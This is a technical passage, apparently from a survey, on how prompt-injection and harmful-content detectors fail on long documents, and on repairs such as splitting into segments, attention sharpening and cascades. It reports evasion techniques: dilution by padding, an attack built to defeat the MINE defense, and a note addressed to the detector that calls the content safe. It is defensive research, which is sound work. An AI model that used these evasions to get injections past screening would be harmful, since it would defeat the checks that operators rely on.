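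Phan and colleagues attribute the first two of these increases to the longer text diluting the warning. The results for Reminder fit this account. On Llama-3.1-70B it lowered the attack success rate from 70.5% to 43.1% in short contexts but gave no protection in long ones. On the other two models it did little even in short contexts, so length could not weaken it much. Sandwich was no less effective in long contexts on any model, perhaps because it places the user's task after the document, close to where the answer begins. But the instructional defense kept its modest effect on Qwen3 in long contexts, so dilution does not weaken every warning.

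INDIRECT-PIA blocked every attack at both lengths, which is the best evidence here that a trained detector can handle longer documents. Llama-3.1-70B still answered between 82% and 87% of the long-context questions correctly under four of the five attacks, so the detector must have removed the injections and usually left the answer in place, rather than blocking attacks by deleting the whole text.

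Under the fifth attack, which leads into the injection through an imitated conversation, accuracy was only 4.0% in short contexts and 20.0% in long ones. The detector stopped the injection but apparently removed the evidence with it. The test also favors INDIRECT-PIA because the detector and the original short benchmark come from the same research paper, and because the added text is encyclopedic prose, which probably contains few instructions that could cause false alarms.

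Length mattered more when the attacker knew how MINE works. Phan and colleagues designed an attack that places two passages matching the document's topic at opposite ends of the text. Against MINE on Llama-3.1-70B, it succeeded in 4.8% of short contexts and 23.2% of long ones. Against Sandwich, the rate rose from 16.3% to 39.8%. MINE keeps five passages from a short context and 40 from a long one, so a well-disguised injection has more chances to be among them. INDIRECT-PIA still blocked every attack, but with it the model answered only 6.2% of the questions correctly in short contexts and 23.2% in long ones.

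### Language models prompted to detect injections

A developer can also ask a general language model whether a text contains an injection. Some of these models lose little accuracy on longer texts. In the probe study by Kramár and colleagues, for example, Gemini 2.5 Flash detected long cyberattack requests as well as short ones, but these were harmful requests rather than injections.

For a master's thesis at the National College of Ireland, *LLM based prompt injection detection accuracy*, Prudnikovas (2025) placed 1,001 injections in the middle of news articles of different lengths and asked five models to identify them. One prompt gave the instruction only before the text, and the other repeated it afterwards. The table shows accuracy in per cent by the number of tokens added.

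| Model and prompt | None | 838 | 4,826 | 10,455 | 50,263 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, single instruction | 87.1 | 96.9 | 91.1 | 97.3 | 96.3 |
| GPT-4.1, repeated instruction | 94.7 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 98.8 | 98.2 |
| Mistral Large, repeated instruction | 53.9 | 92.3 | 32.5 | 93.7 | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick, repeated instruction | 30.9 | 33.0 | 12.4 | – | – |
| Ministral 3B, single instruction | 31.1 | 74.8 | 36.2 | 69.5 | 13.6 |
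| Ministral 3B, repeated instruction | 49.9 | 52.8 | 51.2 | 25.6 | 4.5 |

GPT-4.1 was at least as accurate with 50,000 added tokens as with none. Ministral 3B, a much smaller model, missed nearly every injection at that length. Prudnikovas concludes that padding a document helps an attacker little against a strong model but may work against a small one.

This is student work with a weak design, so it supports only a modest conclusion. The test includes just three harmless inputs, and a model that called every text suspicious would score 99.7%. GPT-4.1 could therefore have a high false positive rate despite its high accuracy. The test also uses only one article per length, so differences between articles look like effects of length. Mistral Large's accuracy drops from 92.3% to 32.5% on the 4,826-token article and then returns to 93.7%, which suggests that something about that article mattered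 more than its length.

Biswas tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as a prompted detector on far more harmless texts, but didn't vary their length. On injections that change the form of the answer, Qwen's AUC was 0.909, against 0.625 for the larger Prompt Guard 2 model and 0.424 for the ProtectAI detector. But with a threshold chosen on short prompts, Qwen missed 80.5% of these injections and flagged only 0.1% of clean documents, so the threshold was too high for documents.

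Because prompted detectors follow instructions, they are also vulnerable to instructions addressed to them in the text they check. When Biswas added a short message telling the detector that the content was safe, the miss rate of Qwen2.5-7B rose from 70.8% to 80.9%.

A model that recognizes injections when asked may still follow them during other work. In LongPIBench, GPT-4.1 followed between 68% and 98% of the authority injections, depending on the task. These injections differ from the ones it identified in the thesis, so the two results are not directly comparable. Liu and colleagues also report average success rates against two newer models on the long-document tasks, 61% for GPT-5.6 and 98% for Qwen3.5-9B. Without an injection, the two models produced the attacker's preferred result in 8% and 10% of cases.

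## Splitting long inputs into segments, and other repairs at screening time

An operator whose classifier has a 512-token window can truncate a longer document at the limit, reject it, run the classifier on the whole document anyway, or split it into segments and score each one. All four options leave the classifier's weights unchanged, but they differ in which harmful passages they let through and how many harmless documents they block.

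### What happens to text beyond the limit

Truncation adds no computation. The classifier still scores a single short text, so a longer document does not cause more false alarms, but text after the cutoff cannot affect the verdict. Semalith v1.4 truncates at 256 tokens and Opus Moderation 4 Neo at 512.

Rejecting all overlong texts blocks the harmless ones along with the harmful ones. This can work for a short web form but not for a service that summarizes reports. When software for an encoder with a learned position table stops with an error on a long text, the effect is the same as rejection if the surrounding code then blocks the text. If that code instead treats a missing verdict as "safe", every such text gets through.

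Running the classifier on the whole text only makes sense if its effective length is long enough, as GuardionAI claims for ModernGuard-1.

Splitting a long input keeps each segment close to the lengths most classifiers were trained on. Meta recommends it for Llama Prompt Guard 2 and links to code that runs the detector on many segments in parallel.

| Response | Harmful passage beyond the limit | Harmless long document | Example |
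|---|---|---|---|
| Cut off | reaches the main model unseen | passes as often as a short text | Semalith v1.4 |
| Reject | never reaches the main model | never reaches it either | encoder that stops with an error |
| Run anyway | depends on the effective length | depends on how scores shift with length | ModernGuard-1 |
| Split | gets the same check as a short text | more segments, more chances of a false alarm | SusFactor |

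### Segment size and overlap

SusFactor, a proprietary injection detector from the vendor 0DIN, splits long texts automatically, as described on Mozilla.ai's documentation page *SusFactor*. The encoder accepts 512 tokens, two of which are markers, so a segment can contain 510 tokens of text. If a text is longer, the first segment covers tokens 0 to 509 and the second covers tokens 460 to 969, so neighboring segments share 50 tokens. The detector scores each segment separately, flags the whole text if any segment's attack probability reaches 0.5, and returns the highest segment score.

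For a text of *N* tokens, with segments of *w* tokens and an overlap of *o*, the number of segments is

$$n=1+\left\lceil\frac{N-w}{w-o}\right\rceil$$

A document of 100,000 tokens gives 218 segments.

Overlapping the segments by 50 tokens ensures that every passage of up to 51 tokens fits completely into at least one segment. A 60-token passage fits unless it begins at one of nine positions out of every 460, and even then one segment contains at least 55 of its tokens. Without overlap, a boundary could split that passage into two halves of 30 tokens. The overlap adds about 11% to the number of tokens processed.

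SusFactor averages the token vectors within each segment, so a short attack can be diluted even in a segment that fits the window. In the earlier mean-pooling example, the text with the 60-token attack averages −0.29 in a 510-token segment, which is a miss, but +0.41 in a 256-token segment. SusFactor's trained encoder may do better than this simple rule because it mixes information between tokens before averaging.

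Splitting reduces the computation full attention requires, because the 218 segments contain about 57 million token pairs, while the undivided document contains 10 billion. But at the speeds Meta reports for 512 tokens, the larger Prompt Guard 2 model would still take 20 seconds to process the segments one after another, and the smaller one would take 4.2 seconds. Processing them in parallel is faster but needs more hardware.

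0DIN also offers SusFactor as a hosted service with unpublished segment settings. According to Mozilla.ai's page, the local and hosted versions can give different results on very long inputs, so an operator who switches between them should retest the threshold.

### How false alarms add up

The earlier false-alarm formula for tokens works for segments too. With *n* independent segments and a false positive rate of *p* for each, the classifier flags a clean document with probability

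$$1-(1-p)^n$$

The next table applies this to SusFactor's segment size and overlap. The 1% rate per segment is an assumption for the example.

| Document length (tokens) | Segments | Clean documents flagged at 1% per segment | Rate per segment needed for 1% per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510 | 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 5,000 | 11 | 10% | 0.091% |
| 10,000 | 22 | 20% | 0.046% |
| 30,000 | 66 | 48% | 0.015% |
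| 100,000 | 218 | 89% | 0.005% |

Even a few segments can raise the false positive rate for a whole input. *WAInjectBench* (2025), a benchmark of injection detectors for web agents, includes a set of 120 webpages averaging 6.7 text segments each. One detector has a false positive rate of 2.48% per segment, which *WAInjectBench* converts to about 15.5% per page under the same assumption of independence.

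An operator can raise the threshold to reach the lower false positive rate per segment, but the classifier then misses more attacks. Meta measured 97.5% recall for the larger Prompt Guard 2 model at a false positive rate of 1%, and recall could be much worse at a rate about 200 times lower.

### Why segment errors are not independent

The segments of a document share an author, a subject and a style, so a classifier that wrongly flags one of them is more likely to flag others. Suppose 5% of an operator's documents are security manuals, and the classifier wrongly flags a fifth of the segments in the manuals and none in the other documents. The average rate is still 1% per segment. With 218 segments in each document, the classifier flags practically every manual and nothing else, so it flags 5% of documents instead of 89%. The operator sees far fewer false alarms overall, but people who work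 with security manuals can hardly use the service.

Whether or not the segments are independent, the rate per document cannot exceed the number of segments times the average rate per segment. For 218 segments, a rate of 1%/218, or 0.0046%, per segment therefore guarantees at most 1% per document. This per-segment rate is almost the same as the target for independent segments, but it can be much stricter than necessary when they are dependent.

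Operators can avoid the assumption by recording the highest segment score in each clean document and choosing a threshold that only 1% of these scores exceed. The highest score tends to rise with the number of segments, so each range of lengths needs its own threshold. If none of 300 randomly chosen clean documents exceeds the threshold, operators can be 95% confident that the false positive rate is below about 1%.

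Chen and colleagues measured how false positives grow when guards process a text in segments. They tested six of the generative guards from their dilution tests on non-overlapping segments of 64 to 512 words. The table shows the average false positive rate, with the number of segments in brackets.

| Text length (words) | 64-word segments | 128-word | 256-word | 512-word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 21.8% (4) | 17.8% (2) | 14.2% (1) | 14.2% (1) |
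| 1,024 | 30.8% (16) | 24.9% (8) | 20.8% (4) | 16.6% (2) |
| 4,096 | 44.3% (64) | 35.2% (32) | 27.8% (16) | 22.2% (8) |
| 16,384 | 64.2% (256) | 48.9% (128) | 39.1% (64) | 29.7% (32) |
| 32,768 | 75.5% (512) | 57.7% (256) | 45.4% (128) | 34.9% (64) |

With 512-word segments, the false positive rate rises from 16.6% for two segments to 22.2% for eight. If each further segment had independently added false alarms at the same pace, the rate for 64 segments would be about 59%, but the measured rate is 34.9%. Correlated errors would slow the increase like this, and so would averaging over six guards with very different false positive rates, because the most sensitive guards get close to their maximum rate after only a few segments.

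Ordinary documents could add false alarms even faster than this Wikipedia filler, which guards had screened in advance.

### What splitting gains on six guards

Chen and colleagues also measured F1 at each length. A guard that flagged every input would score 73.3, because 58% of the inputs contain a harmful needle.

| Text length (words) | Unmodified | 64-word segments | 128-word | 256-word | 512-word |
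|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 82.71 | 81.47 | 81.92 | 81.70 | 81.70 |
| 1,024 | 73.75 | 79.86 | 79.90 | 79.20 | 77.78 |
| 4,096 | 59.76 | 79.53 | 79.77 | 79.37 | 78.24 |
| 16,384 | 49.16 | 77.28 | 78.38 | 78.27 | 77.71 |
| 32,768 | 40.21 | 76.06 | 77.36 | 78.10 | 77.54 |

At 32,768 words, splitting raises F1 from 40.21 to about 78. At 256 words, F1 is about a point lower with splitting, probably because of some other difference between the two runs. A 256-word text fits into a single segment of 256 or 512 words, so the guard should give the same result with or without splitting.

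Splitting helps on long texts, but the gain is smaller than it looks from F1 alone. With 64-word segments, the guards have an F1 of 76 at 32,768 words even though they wrongly flag three quarters of the harmless inputs. With 512-word segments, F1 is 77.54 and the false positive rate is 34.9%, which together imply an average recall of roughly 79%. Without splitting, recall was 28.8% and the false positive rate was about 16%, so the 512-word segments raised recall by about 50 points and the false positive rate by about 19.

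The best segment size also depends on the operator's traffic. On the longest inputs, 256-word segments scored half a point higher on F1 than 512-word segments, but their false positive rate was 10 points higher, so the larger segments are better when most documents are harmless.

### Sharpening selected attention heads

Splitting removes filler from around the harmful passage. Attention-head sharpening, Chen and colleagues' other repair, leaves the text whole and increases the contrast in a few attention heads. It divides the scores of these heads by a temperature τ below 1 before the softmax:

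$$a_{ij}=\operatorname{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\tau\sqrt d}\right)$$

At a temperature of 0.5, every difference between two scores doubles. In the earlier softmax example with 32,768 tokens, this raises the single token's attention share from 1.2% to 83%. But if an irrelevant token has the highest score, lowering the temperature raises that token's share instead.

Chen and colleagues apply the temperature only to the retrieval heads, to avoid disturbing heads that send most of their attention to fixed markers in the prompt. They used labeled needles to find the retrieval heads, but the method needs no labels once those heads are identified.

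For texts of 512 words or more, sharpening the top 10% of heads at a temperature of 0.5 worked best on average. At 32,768 words it raised F1 from 40.21 to 56.22, less than half the gain from splitting. At 256 words it raised F1 slightly, from 82.71 to 83.67, but sharpening the same heads more strongly, at a temperature of 0.1, lowered F1 to 79.04.

Sharpening requires access to the guard's internal attention computation, so it works only on open-weight models. An operator can split inputs for any classifier, including one behind a paid interface.

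### Choosing the repair by length

The best setting depends on the length of the text, so Chen and colleagues combined each repair with a routing table. The guard first classifies the whole text, and an "unsafe" result is final. Otherwise, the system applies the setting that had the best F1 in earlier tests for that length and type of text (prompt or model answer). In some cases, that means no change. Chen and colleagues used 70% of the needles to fill in the table and the rest to test it.

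The next table shows average F1 for the six guards, with the false positive rate in brackets. The second and third test sets consist of model answers and reasoning texts that the researchers lengthened with Wikipedia passages.

| Test set | Unmodified | Routed splitting | Routed sharpening | F1 from flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main test, held-out needles | 64.86 (16.92%) | 82.03 (29.40%) | 76.41 (21.94%) | about 73 |
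| Qwen3G-long | 51.82 (26.33%) | 78.47 (31.53%) | 71.41 (20.44%) | 69.9 |
| RShield-long | 53.58 (24.85%) | 76.03 (23.73%) | 68.81 (15.79%) | 50.4 |

On the main test, routed splitting raises F1 by 17 points and the false positive rate by 12 points. RShield-long gives the best evidence for splitting. Only a third of its inputs are harmful, so flagging more of everything would do little to raise F1. Splitting raises F1 there by 22 points, with almost no change in the false positive rate.

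False positives fall in some cases even though the routing rule never overturns an "unsafe" verdict, probably because some of the guard's outputs are unreadable. An unreadable answer to a harmless text counts as a false positive but not as an "unsafe" verdict, so the system tries again. If the guard then answers "safe", the text no longer counts as a false positive.

Most of the improvement comes from splitting and very little from the routing table. Over five test sets, the average score was 61.77 for the unmodified guards, 82.16 with one fixed segment size for each guard, and 83.56 with full routing. Two of the sets contain only attacks, so their scores do not reflect false alarms.

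The benefit varies greatly between guards. Averaged over the five sets, routed splitting added about 40 points for each of the two NemotronGuard models, 26 for LlamaGuard3 and 23 for YuFeng-XGuard. It added only 1.75 points for Qwen3Guard and lowered PolyGuard's average by 0.08. Those two guards had the best scores on the main test before any repair.

Routed splitting processes 1.44 times as many tokens as a single pass at 256 words and 2.94 times as many at 32,768, because the guard reads a long text once whole and again in pieces, each with its own copy of the guard's instructions. Routed sharpening needs at most one extra pass, so its total rises only from 1.48 to 1.76 times that of a single pass.

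Splitting also helped with other kinds of filler. F1 rose from 67.9 to 80.0 in source code, from 57.4 to 74.1 in Chinese text and from 47.0 to 71.0 in chat conversations. The result for conversations is only slightly better than the 66.7 that flagging everything would give, since half the needles in this test are harmful.

### Splitting documents that may contain injections

Injections are a harder case for splitting, because many don't sound harmful even in isolation. In an appendix to LongPIBench, Liu and colleagues split each document into segments of equal token length and flagged the document if a detector flagged any segment. Smaller segments reduced the share of missed injections for most detectors but greatly increased false positives. Larger segments had the opposite effect. No detector balanced missed injections and false positives well at any segment size.

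More segments mean more chances of a false alarm, as in the arithmetic above. Small segments also leave out context that could show an instruction is harmless. For example, "run this command as administrator" looks more suspicious alone than under the heading of an installation guide.

Large segments keep that context, but the same context can also hide a real injection. In Biswas's experiment, about 100 words of coherent text hid an instruction from the ProtectAI detector, and a 510-token segment contains far more than that. Using 100-token segments would limit this effect, but would split a 10,000-token paper into at least 100 segments. If the detector wrongly flagged 1% of clean segments, and its errors were independent, it would flag 63% of clean papers.

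Splitting also has an inherent limit, because a verdict that combines separate segment scores cannot take into account how the content of one segment relates to that of another.

### Cascades

A cascade runs a classifier that needs little compute on every input and a second one that needs more, usually a language model, on the uncertain cases. The system compares the first classifier's score with two thresholds. It treats the input as harmless if the score is at or below the lower threshold, and flags it if the score is at or above the upper one. Inputs that score in between go to the second classifier.

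Kramár and colleagues tested cascades in their study of Gemini probes. A probe reads activations that Gemini has already computed, which costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as running a separate language model on the same text. When the probe deferred about 8% of inputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weighted error was lower than for the probe or Flash alone. A cascade that cost about a fiftieth as much as running Flash on every input also had a lower error than Flash. Because the probe adds almost nothing to the cost, this corresponds to deferring roughly 2% of inputs.

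The confidence intervals are wide and overlap for most of the settings compared. The team also compared cascade settings on the test data, which may make the best one look slightly better than it would in use. Deferring more cases to the language model reduced the error only up to a point. After that the error rose, because the language model changed some of the probe's correct classifications to wrong ones. Replacing Flash with the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a worse result at every level of cost.

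### When the first stage misses long inputs

The language model can correct only the errors it receives. Let *a* be the share of attacks that score at or below the lower threshold, *d* the share that the cheap classifier defers, and *m* the language model's miss rate on those. The cascade then misses

$$a+d\,m$$

of the attacks. If the first stage confidently passes 80% of long attacks, the miss rate is at least 80%, however good the language model is.

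Dilution causes this kind of confident error. In the mean-pooling example, suppose the cascade defers every text with an average between −0.5 and +0.5 to the language model. If a text contains a 60-token attack, its average drops below −0.5 once the text has more than 720 tokens. The cascade then treats the text as harmless and never runs the language model on it.

Several of the Gemini probes would make poor first stages for this reason. At their normal thresholds, the mean-pooled probe and the attention probe missed most of the long attacks. Flash could detect nearly all of these attacks, but either probe would forward few of them to it. The exact number lost would depend on how far below the threshold the attacks score. With the probe that averages over ten-token windows, at most 3% of long attacks would pass without review, as long as the lower threshold is no higher than the probe's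 normal one.

An overall error score can obscure failures on long inputs. The attention probe missed 29 times as many long attacks as the ten-token probe, but its weighted test error was 3.53%, compared with 2.64% for the ten-token probe.

If the first stage raises too many alarms, the system can wrongly flag harmless inputs, because it flags any input that scores above an upper threshold without having the language model check it. The 20-head maximum probe flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. An operator can prevent most of these errors by removing the upper threshold so that the language model checks every alarm, but this takes more compute.

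The same arrangement could make splitting practical. At a false positive rate of 1% per segment, a clean document of 100,000 tokens produces about two false alarms on average. If the language model reads only the flagged segments, it processes about 1,100 tokens instead of 100,000. To bring the false positive rate down to 1% per document, the model would have to clear about 99.5% of the wrongly flagged segments, if errors are independent. It would also have to classify each segment without the rest of the document.

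Alternatively, the operator can send every text beyond the first stage's effective length straight to the language model. The share of requests sent this way is a poor measure of the compute needed. If 980 of 1,000 requests have 200 tokens each and the other 20 are documents of 20,000 tokens each, the documents are 2% of the requests but 67% of the tokens.
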